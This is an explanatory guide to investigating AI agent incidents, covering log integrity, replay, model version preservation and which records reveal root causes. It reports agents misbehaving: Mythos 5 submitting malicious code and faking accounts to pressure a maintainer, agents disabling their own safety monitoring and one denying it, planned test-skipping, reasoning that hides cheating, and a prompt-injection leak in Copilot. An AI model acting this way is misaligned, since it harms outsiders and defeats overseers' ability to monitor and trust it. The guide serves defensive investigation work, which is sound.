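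### Keeping the copies intact

Once responders have a copy, they must be able to show that nobody has changed it. They should compute a hash of each file immediately and store the list of hashes somewhere else. Anyone can later recompute the hashes, and even a one-character change to a file would produce a different hash. Analysts should work on a second copy and leave the first alone.

A custody note records how people handled the evidence, which a hash cannot show. For the orders incident, it might show that an engineer copied the session folder from the database server at 11:05 UTC, which command she used, where she put the copy, and who received access that afternoon. It should also list what she had already changed, such as pausing the container. The note takes a few minutes to write at the time but may be impossible to reconstruct a month later.

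Clock errors also matter because investigators combine logs from several machines. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a hypothetical case in which a person approves an email at 10:02:11 and the mail gateway logs its delivery at 10:02:15. If the approval server's clock were five seconds fast, the approval would appear to come after the delivery. Machines should synchronise their clocks automatically. Responders should record any remaining difference from UTC, but should not correct a system's clock until they have copied the system.

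Forwarding logs to separate storage before an incident protects them from both the agent and a restore, as long as the storage account lets the harness add entries but not change or delete them.

### What a hash chain can prove

A hash chain links log entries so that later changes become visible. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the content of entry i, and H is the hash function. If someone edits entry 57, its hash changes and no longer matches the value that entry 58 depends on. Removing an entry from the middle or swapping two entries breaks the chain in the same way.

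The overhead is small. The complete system that Bindschaedler and colleagues tested added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, or about 10 milliseconds and 100 KB for a run with 200 events. It detected all the edits, deletions and reorderings in their tests without false alarms.

*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-assisted genetic design, points out that if someone removes the last 20 entries from a hash chain, the shorter chain still passes the check. An administrator with full control could also rewrite the log from any point and recompute all the later hashes. Comparing the log with an independent copy of the latest hash and the number of entries exposes both changes. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their copy on a blockchain, but they consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. A blockchain is useful mainly when organisations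 in a dispute have not agreed on a third party to trust.

A company can keep a hash chain and still delete personal data. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the chain covers hashes of the content, while the content is encrypted and stored separately. An operator can erase old content, add an entry recording the erasure, and still verify the chain. The remaining hash could still reveal content that is easily guessed, such as a phone number.

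Even a perfect hash chain proves only that the entries have not changed since someone fixed their hashes, not that they were true or that the harness recorded everything. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to aider, a coding agent. They made aider omit the model's reply from its record in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in another 14, and the chain passed verification in all 28.

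Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a research coding agent that accepts one tool call per reply. When the model requested several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved neither it nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one left requested calls out of the record in 19 of 28 runs with one model, yet each record still looked complete.

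Careful reading is a poor safeguard against such gaps. When Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records, the best of three AI models flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

### Comparing the log with a second record

A second record helps if something other than the harness writes it. Dai and colleagues placed a logging proxy between the harness and the model, and separately recorded which processes started and which files changed. They then compared this ledger with the harness's own record to find events that might have been left out of the harness's record or invented in it.

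In 84 runs with a previously unused model and rules fixed in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, though it detected SWE-agent's genuine omissions. The tests covered five coding agents and tasks lasting at most seven minutes, so they do not show how well the method works on an agent that runs for days.

The second record has to cover actions as well as text. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model. The proxy recorded the false result because that was what the model received. The process log contained the test program's own exit code, so it exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

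None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A deployer can often assemble one from systems it already has, such as a model gateway, database log or mail server. It can also check that record against the provider's stored copies, which matched the ledger exactly for all 708 model calls in the 84 runs. This is another reason to send a preservation request early. A deployer with a zero data retention contract would not have that check.

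Comparing an agent's log with other records may reveal a gap but not its cause. In one of Zhao's constructed cases, an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao leaves the question open until another record shows who sent the email. Giving the agent an account that no person uses, before any incident, would rule out the last explanation.

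## Preserving the model version and replaying the incident

Logs can show what an agent did and often what it had read beforehand. An investigator usually has to run the model again to find out whether one sentence in its input caused a deletion. That works only if the investigator knows which model ran and can still access it.

### Why a product name does not identify the model

Every request to a model provider names a model, but many names are aliases that the provider can later point to another version. In 2024, OpenAI's name `gpt-4o` referred first to a version from May and then to one from August. In 2025, Google had names ending in "latest" that moved to each new release. Providers usually also offer dated names, which should keep referring to the same version. A deployer that puts the dated name in its agent's settings avoids the most common confusion about which version ran.

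Even a dated model name may not identify exactly what ran during the incident. A provider may route requests between models or server configurations without telling the customer, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers can silently replace the checkpoint (a saved set of model weights) without changing the model's name. In a product such as a chat assistant, the provider may also change its own system prompt, which changes the behaviour even when the model stays the same.

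An incident may also involve a model that was still under development. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes an intrusion in January 2026 to "an early version of Claude Opus 4.6". Someone who tests the released Claude Opus 4.6 might therefore be testing different weights.

Anthropic found that intrusion only in August, and a provider can retire a model in less time than that discovery took. In 2025, Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. In November of that year, it committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A retired Claude model should therefore still exist, but a customer can't run it without Anthropic's help. These terms differ between providers and change over time, so the deployer should save the policy in force on the day of the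 incident.

### What to record with the version

An agent's behaviour depends on more than the model's weights. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, traces the variation to several layers of the system. A replay has to hold each layer fixed or account for the difference.

| What to record | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Model name requested, model name returned, request identifier and time | The provider can use them to look up what answered |
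| Temperature, limits on which tokens the model may choose, random seed and reasoning effort | They change how likely each action is |
| The complete context, including the system prompt | A missing sentence may be the cause |
| Tool definitions | The model chooses among the tools it sees, partly by their descriptions |
| Harness version, with its rules for parsing, retries and timeouts | The same model output can lead to a different command |
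| Retrieved passages and the version of the document index | The same search may return other passages today |
| Tool results and their times | A database or web page may have changed since |
| For a self-hosted model, a hash of the weights, the serving software, numerical precision and hardware | Small numerical differences can change the output |

Some harnesses already save part of this. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw's session records include the configured thinking level and any override of the default model or provider.

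Temperature shows why the settings matter. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest scores. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example in which a customer-support agent can look up an order, escalate the case, ask a question or deny the request, and each action is a single token. The agent denies the request 1.9% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 0.1% of the time at 0.5. If the incident happened at 1 and an investigator replayed it at 0.5, the denial would appear roughly once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in 50.

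### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same input should produce the same output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, tested this on an open model, Qwen3-235B. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

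The cause is that computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A model server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. This slightly shifts the tokens' scores. If two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can change which one is chosen, and all the later text depends on that choice. The output therefore depends partly on how busy the server was, which the customer can't see.

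Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affected the order, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, which is 61.5% longer and a throughput loss of about 38%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) misreports this as a 61.5% loss of throughput. It also describes a later system, LLM-42, which enforces repeatable output only for the requests that need it, so the overhead depends on how many do. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

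A deployer that hosts its own model can therefore replay an incident exactly, but only if this mode was already on when the incident happened. If the deployer turns it on afterwards, the replays will match each other but won't necessarily match the model's original answer.

Customers of commercial services have less control. *The Great Pretender* (2026) sent each test prompt ten times to two Claude models at temperature zero. The outputs matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Some services accept a random seed, but Hydari and Iqbal note that providers may promise only a best effort to honour it. A single rerun that differs from the incident therefore proves very little.

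### Playback, resampling and changing one input

Investigators use the word "replay" for three procedures that answer different questions.

Playback means stepping through the record with the stored model outputs and tool results, without calling the model. It shows what the model had in its context at each step. An investigator can also feed the stored outputs through the same version of the harness to check that they produce the command that ran. This would expose a harness that had filled in the wrong database name. Playback can't show whether the model would make the same request again, or which part of the context led to it.

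Resampling means giving the model the context it had at a chosen step and letting it respond many times. The share of reruns in which the harmful act recurs estimates how likely the act was from that point. No tools have to run if the investigator counts only the next tool call. But if the agent continues past that call, it will soon make requests that have no stored result, and the investigator will need a way to simulate the replies.

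The step from which the reruns start affects what they can reveal. Suppose the orders table disappears in 3% of the reruns that start just before the agent opened a certain document, and in 90% of those that start just after. The document is then the obvious place to look. Reruns that start only from the last step before the deletion would not show this difference, because the agent had already read the document by then.

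To test a suspected cause, the investigator changes only one input and compares how often the act occurs with and without the change. For the orders table, the investigator could replace a misleading sentence in the document with a neutral one of similar length. If the rate drops from 90% to 3%, the sentence was probably a cause. If the rate stays at 90%, the sentence may still have contributed, because a second instruction may have been enough to cause the act by itself. The investigator can test for this by removing both.

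Differences between tools can make the comparison harder to interpret. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) avoids this by using simulated tools that always return the same result for the same request, so any variation comes from the model. The same setup suits an incident replay.

### Keeping a replay away from live systems

A replayed agent sends real requests if its tools still work. If it still has its old credentials, a faithful replay of a table deletion would delete the table again. The replay could also send emails, charge customers, or add entries to the logs that investigators are still examining.

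Telling the model that it is in a simulation offers no protection. Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which evaluators had told Claude this, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the open internet. Investigators should therefore remove all working credentials, replace the tools with simulated ones and block the network. If the model runs at an outside provider, the machine running the agent should be able to reach only that provider. Before starting the agent, investigators should test the block by trying to reach another address from that machine.

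### The UK AI Security Institute's replay of its July incident

A study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, shows how changing an input on replay works in practice. In July 2026, AISI was testing whether AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge, and it had given them internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs among the 43 that used its model Claude Mythos 5.

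In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", so it might have attacked them because it thought they were characters in the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and shortened it with the same compaction process as in the original evaluation. In the summary, they replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the agent was on the real internet.

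The researchers ran 25 samples at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, and allowed each sample up to 50 turns. Another model simulated the tool results, and there was no internet connection. The researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly, outside the task, whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. After Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

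Correcting the misunderstanding had no effect on the attack rate, so it doesn't appear to have been the deciding cause. The explicit prohibition greatly reduced the rate but didn't bring it to zero. The results also suggest that interviewing a model is no substitute for replaying the incident, because anyone who had only asked Mythos 5 about the attack would have expected it to stop.

Mythos 5 had already planned the attack when the replay began, so the study does not show how often the model would start one. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. They put the prohibition in the summary, whereas a deployer would normally put it in the system prompt or the user's instructions, where it might have a different effect. They suspect that training favoured reasoning that lets the model finish its task, but they had no details of the training and call their evidence for this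 indirect.

Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the main replay results because it so often concluded that it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but it showed more awareness that someone might be testing its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). The researchers could not tell whether it was safer or just better at recognising the test.

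### How many reruns are enough

Twenty-five samples per level were enough for AISI because Mythos 5 attacked so consistently. Rare acts need many more. If an act recurs with probability p in each rerun, the chance of seeing it at least once in n reruns is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an act recurs in 2% of reruns, investigators need 149 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3).

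| How often the act recurs | Reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Rerunning a single step 149 times is practical. With a context of 50,000 tokens, it takes about 7.5 million input tokens. Rerunning a 200-step job from the beginning 149 times, with the same average context, would take about 1.5 billion.

Testing what caused an act takes more reruns than reproducing it once. Suppose the act recurs in 2% of reruns and removing a sentence from the prompt prevents it entirely. With 150 reruns of each version, the investigator would expect about three occurrences with the sentence and none without it. But if the sentence made no difference, three occurrences would still all fall in the group with the sentence one time in eight. With 300 reruns of each, the investigator would expect six occurrences against none,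 a split that would happen by chance one time in 64.

Small samples also leave wide margins of error. After AISI's explicit prohibition, there were 3 attacks in 25 samples, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 31%.

Suppose 149 reruns produce no deletion. This is good evidence that the deletion rate under the replay's conditions is below about 2%. The database log and the transcript are much better evidence of what the agent did in the incident, so the reruns don't clear it. The deletion could also still recur. If the true rate were 0.1%, 149 reruns would produce no deletion 86% of the time, yet an agent doing the job 1,000 times a day would delete the table about once a day.

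The replay may also differ from the incident in ways that nobody noticed, such as a missing document or a simulated tool that the model identifies as fake. A different model version is the most serious difference. In a broader AISI evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. An investigator who could run only Mythos 5.1 on those scenarios would have about a 60% chance of seeing no attempt in 149 runs. They might then wrongly conclude that the original harness or prompt was to blame, or that a recent fix had worked.

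The point at which a replay starts also matters. When Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the July incident with the attack already under way, Mythos 5.1 frequently continued the attack.

### Model version attestation

Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that investigators need "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving context that produced it. In their hypothetical case of a fraudulent financial assistant, the regulator saves the transcripts and the reported version names, but later learns that the provider has already updated the model. The regulator can no longer check whether the model it examined was the one that caused the harm.

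No such attestation exists as standard practice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the EU AI Act's record-keeping rules point towards it but do not define a mechanism. Only the provider can see which weights processed a request, and a signed version label proves only that the provider issued the label, not that those weights ran. The deployer usually holds the retrieval state and the harness settings, so neither party can produce the whole link alone.

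A deployer can get part of the way with what is available now:

- If it hosts an open model itself, it can hash the weights and record the serving software. This is the strongest substitute, although someone else still has to trust the deployer's records.
- If it uses a provider's service, it can request a dated version, save the identifiers that come back with each response, and ask the provider to confirm in writing which version answered. Some services also return a code for the server configuration, as OpenAI began to do in 2023.
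- It can run a fixed set of harmless test prompts every day and keep the results. If the answers shift between the incident and the replay, the model or the way the provider serves it has probably changed.

The deployer should run each test prompt several times, since Sonnet 4.6 often gave different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. The deployer should compare how often each kind of answer appears and not expect identical text. Even a close match can't prove that the weights are the same, because two versions may answer ordinary prompts similarly but differ on the one that led to the incident.

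### Whether investigators should be able to run a dangerous model

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious agent incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises its 2026 proposal, under which investigators could run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff and use classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

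The AISI study is a strong argument for preserving the model version and replaying the incident. A transcript alone could not have shown that Mythos 5 would keep attacking after someone corrected its mistake about the maintainer, and running Mythos 5.1 instead could have given a misleading answer. The study also shows that a company and an outside body can agree on terms for sharing transcripts. AISI and Anthropic let a small number of researchers at each organisation analyse the unredacted transcripts and gave a larger group redacted versions. They were also arranging for METR to review the incident independently.

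There are good safety reasons to withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion. A model that has broken into other people's systems may do it again, and each additional place that can run it is another place it could be stolen from. A replay deliberately recreates the conditions in which the model caused harm, sometimes with safeguards off, as in AISI's study. Evaluators also make mistakes, and the incidents at AISI and those in Anthropic's September assessment all happened during tests.

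A company can withdraw a model from use without deleting it. It can end all ordinary access, store the encrypted weights offline with the serving software and harness, and let investigators run the model only inside an isolated facility. When they replay the incident, resampling a single step produces text and executes nothing, so it is much safer than letting the agent work for 50 turns, even with simulated tools. Deleting the model before the investigation has finished seems justified only if the company can't keep the weights secure.

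Investigators who work inside the company's facility still depend on the company to load the right model. The company could reduce that dependence by giving a regulator or METR a hash of the weights on the day it withdraws the model. The investigators could then check that nobody had swapped or altered the weights since. They would still need the request logs to connect those weights to the incident.

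## Which records a root-cause analysis most needs

A replay can test a suspected cause, but investigators first need to know which causes to suspect. When an agent deletes a table in a live database, the database log may contain the same command whether the agent followed a bad instruction, obeyed hostile text in a document, or left out the database name and the harness filled in the wrong one. The table lists eight common causes and the record that best distinguishes each from the others.

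| Cause | Record that separates it | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear or wrong instructions | System prompt and user's messages, as the model received them | The harmful act is a reasonable reading of them |
| Hostile text in retrieved material | The retrieved text and its source | It contains an instruction that nobody in charge of the agent wrote |
| Poor judgement by the model | Full context at that step, with the model's response | The context was sound and sufficient, but the model still chose badly |
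| Faulty or ambiguous tool | Tool definition, arguments and result, with the affected system's own log | The request was right but the effect was wrong, or the tool's description allowed two readings |
| Excessive permissions | Scope of the credential at the time | The credential allowed something the task never needed |
| Contaminated memory | History of the agent's notes, with the source of each | A false note dates from an earlier session |
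| Changed model or configuration | Version identifiers and a dated list of changes | The same job was harmless before the change |
| Influence from another agent | Messages between agents, with the sender of each | The instruction came from an agent, not a person |

Several of these causes often act together. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan describe an agent that sends a user's private data to an outsider because of instructions hidden on a web page. The hostile page is one cause, and the harness's failure to filter it is another. An investigation that stops at the first plausible cause may miss one that is easier to fix. Excessive permissions, in particular, usually explain why a harmful act succeeded but not why the agent attempted it.

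Poor judgement is the hardest cause to establish, because the investigator has to rule out most of the others first. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer support agent that normally looks up a customer's orders before answering, but offers generic advice when the order service limits its requests. An investigator who didn't check the tool's error messages could mistake this for poor judgement.

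*RoboQuest* (2026), a test of agents in simulated physical environments, has a useful rule for such cases. A failure counts as missing evidence if the agent stopped before seeing the deciding evidence, and as a wrong decision if the agent saw it and still chose wrongly. Missing evidence was the largest group of failures for every model tested.

To apply this rule, an investigator needs a record of what the agent saw, kept separate from anything discovered later. *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with geographic information, separates the two for this reason. Without that separation, an investigator could easily blame an agent for deleting a live table when nothing in its context indicated that the table was live.

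### Two lists of what to keep

Ezell and colleagues built their list by grouping the possible causes of an incident and working out what information would show whether each group applied. They adapted methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from an organisation's practices down to an individual's error. The three groups are system factors, such as training data, the system prompt and the harness; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent found; and cognitive errors, meaning failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly.

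They want every incident report to include the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings, basic facts about each tool, and activity logs without private details. Developers and deployers should also keep fuller records for investigators who ask, including the complete inputs and outputs of the model and each harness component, change logs for each model version, and the state of each tool before, during and after use.

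Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak as their case study, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed in 2025. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had confused those instructions with the user's own or had distinguished them and complied anyway. To find out, they would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning text.

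Pustozerova and colleagues relied on expert opinion to produce a table of 17 elements for reporting security incidents. Two editorial authors compared AI agents with other AI systems and drew on input from 23 experts in universities and industry, who commented on their own fields and did not necessarily endorse every part of the work.

Both lists include messages, reasoning text and tool calls. Pustozerova and colleagues add every read and write of memory, which can reveal tampering, and the chain of delegation, which helps locate where a breach began. They also include the messages between agents, because some failures arise only from how agents interact. Their list separates what an agent was allowed to do from what it did. For example, an agent may have had permission to deploy code on its own, but if a person approved the code that exposed private data, investigators have to examine that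 approval too.

Ezell and colleagues pay more attention to how the model came to behave as it does. They would keep records of the training data, feedback and methods behind each update. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had combined to cause this. The 17 elements do not include the model version, which seems an oversight even for security incidents.

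Neither Pustozerova and colleagues nor Ezell and colleagues measured how much each record helps. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which elements should be mandatory. Ezell and colleagues link reasoning text to all three groups of causes, but link retrieved information only to contextual factors. This probably undervalues retrieved information, because investigators need to know whether a warning was in an agent's context to tell whether the agent overlooked it.

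### Finding the decisive error in a log

Experiments on failed agent runs give better evidence of what each record is worth. Many use a definition close to the one from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success:

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

Here Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, τ is the original run, and τ′ is the run with that mistake corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

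Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems in a data set called Who&When. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They spent about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers.

GPT-4o then tried to match the experts' answers. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It found the right step most often when it read one step at a time, but its accuracy was still only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell almost to zero.

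*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the harder task of finding every error in a run and naming its type. The 148 runs contained 841 errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight models, had a combined score for type and location of 18% on research tasks and 5% on coding tasks. Scores fell as logs got longer, and the coding logs were too long for three of the models to process.

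Results have improved since then. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supplied complete records of 220 failed runs, including the input to each agent. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,140 long failed runs, in which a median of 48 steps followed the decisive error. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a model map which steps used the results of earlier ones, then trace the failure back to its source.

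| Study and data | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Who&When | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete records | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| Deng and colleagues, Who&When | 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, part of Who&When Pro | 300 (89 for the agent score) | 85.4% | 80.3% |

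The studies used different models and tasks, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The 80.3% in the last row comes from a data set with deliberately inserted errors and an average of only 7.5 steps per run. Runs in LongRCA Bench average 156 steps and failed naturally, so they are closer to real incidents.

One of Deng and colleagues' examples shows why tool results matter. An agent retrieved a film ranking with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. A second agent left that film out when comparing two rankings, so it counted five shared films instead of six. Without the retrieved table, an investigator could not tell whether the source was wrong or the second agent had misread it.

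People also disagree about the decisive step. When two annotators marked the same run for LongRCA Bench, they agreed on the responsible role 66.1% of the time but on the exact step only 40.3%. In 38.1% of pairs, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. So an auditor should not fault an investigation just because it chose a different step.

The step identified as the decisive error can also depend on the definition used. Suppose a planning agent writes the wrong table name, and a checking agent meant to catch such errors approves it. Under the Who&When definition, the planner made the decisive error. Chen and colleagues would choose the checker's approval, because the system could still have recovered until then. An incident report should describe both steps and state which definition it uses.

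Automated methods may be more useful across many failures than on a single one. On the hand-built system in Who&When, all three original methods correctly identified the agent that failed most often. A company with hundreds of minor failures could use such methods to find its weakest component, but a person should check the cause of any serious incident.

### When part of the record is missing

Chen and colleagues repeated their test after removing parts of the record. The metadata in their table covers the task, the agents' settings and the design of the system.

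| Records available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, inputs and metadata | 66% | 30% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Missing inputs made the cause of a failure hardest to find, especially the step responsible. Chen and colleagues also estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, developers could not reliably identify the cause from outputs alone. Letting the method rerun suspected steps raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a smaller gain than restoring the inputs gave.

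In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) removed one type of record at a time from simulated workflows. In each faulty run, one component selected a valid reference to the wrong item, such as the wrong support ticket. The error became visible only when a later component looked up the reference and updated that item. Five models had to find where the error began.

When the models had only the fields that fit OpenTelemetry's generic conventions, they detected nearly every failure but found its origin in at most 0.5% of cases. A team that records only these fields could therefore be alerted to failures reliably but almost never be able to trace their causes.

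With the complete record, the five models found the origin in 40% to 100% of cases. When Zhu and Pu hid which reference the component had selected, all five scored zero. The design of the test partly explains this drop. The faulty runs came in pairs that became identical once the selection was hidden, so no consistent answer could be right more than half the time. The models scored even lower because they nearly always chose the later step where the reference was looked up. Hiding content also reduced step accuracy to zero on 218 natural failures from Chen and colleagues' collection, but accuracy had been only 10% to 24% with the content visible.

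Accuracy also fell, to 9–66%, without provenance, the record of what each reference pointed to and where documents came from. Adding the components' names and roles to a compact record raised accuracy from 6–62% to 86–100%.

Removing tool data and state changes did not worsen the results of four of the five models. That does not justify ranking tool records low, because the tools in these workflows always worked correctly and so could not have been the cause. In a real agent, the arguments of a tool call may also be the only record of the harmful decision.

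Some bulky logs may add little if the symptom is described precisely. *DataTrace* (2026) told agents diagnosing data faults exactly which test had failed, but withheld the build and test log and the changelog. GPT-5 located the fault in 42% of cases, compared with 43% when it had the logs. There were only ten cases, but the result suggests that responders should carefully record which rows disappeared and when. But a final answer alone is rarely enough. In *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), the linked records contained further information about the failure in 202 of 216 failed runs.

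An incomplete record can also lead to a confident wrong answer. Zhu and Pu tested five models on cases where two origins fitted the evidence equally well, and told them to answer that the evidence was insufficient. Two of the models still named a single origin every time. Asking the models to rule out alternatives first reduced GPT-5.5's unsupported answers from 87.5% to 38.9%, but did not help those two. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) describes a related error, where a method for learning from failures attributed a failure to a damaged record instead of the agent's real mistake. Investigators who use a model to read logs should tell it what is missing and check its conclusion against the original entries.

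### What reasoning text is worth

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) calls reasoning text especially important because it may reveal a plan before the agent acts. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose reasoning contained a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping tests.

But the reasoning text can omit what drove the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers put hints about the answers into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Training can make the text even less reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide it.

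The problem may be growing. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling, when asked, what their reasoning shows.

Investigators can learn more from what an agent's reasoning text contains than from what it omits. If the text includes a plan to use an access token from an unrelated file, and the next tool call uses that token, the two records support each other. But a hostile instruction in the context may have caused the agent's action even if the reasoning never mentions it. Replaying the step without the instruction is a better test of whether it did.

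Chen and colleagues similarly argue from their experiments that the important thing missing from output-only logs is the context of each model call, not reasoning text. Some of those logs already included snippets of reasoning, yet many failures remained ambiguous.

### What the agent says afterwards

An agent's later explanation is weaker evidence than its reasoning text. The model writes the explanation in response to a new question, using whatever is in its context by then, which may be only a summary of the run. The model normally has no record of the internal processing that led to the action.

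In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. An investigator who relied on that denial would have wrongly concluded that the agent had not weakened the monitoring.

An agent's explanation can also mislead in less obvious ways, such as by admitting the act but giving a motive that only sounds plausible, accepting an explanation implied by the question, or describing a check the agent never made. A confession, such as the PocketOS agent's, is therefore no more trustworthy than a denial.

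The agent's explanation can still provide claims to check. If the agent says it counted the rows before deleting a table, the database's query log may show whether it did. Investigators should copy the session before questioning the agent, because the conversation adds to the transcript and may change the agent's memory. They should also save their exact questions. A false answer needs its own investigation, even if it had nothing to do with the original damage.

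### A ranking of the records

The eight kinds of record are ranked below by how much each one helps to explain an incident, not by how soon it disappears. The ranking is a judgement based on this evidence, and no experiment has compared all eight.

1. The full context at the decisive steps, with the model's complete response and exact tool calls
2. Tool results, with times and the identity of the agent and account behind each call
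3. Independent logs of the affected systems
4. The history of memory and retrieved material, including where each item came from
5. Model and harness versions, with settings and recent changes
6. Permissions at the time
7. Reasoning text
8. The agent's later explanation

The context and the response belong together because an investigator must compare what the model received with what it chose. The history of memory and retrieved material ranks above versions mainly because of Zhu and Pu's results on provenance. A full context already includes much of the metadata, such as the prompts and tool definitions, so settings don't need a higher place, even though Chen and colleagues found that removing the metadata lowered step accuracy by seven percentage points.

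If the agent may have altered its own records, or a person may have used its account, the independent logs should come first instead. Permissions rank low for explaining an incident, but narrowing them is often the quickest way to prevent a repeat.

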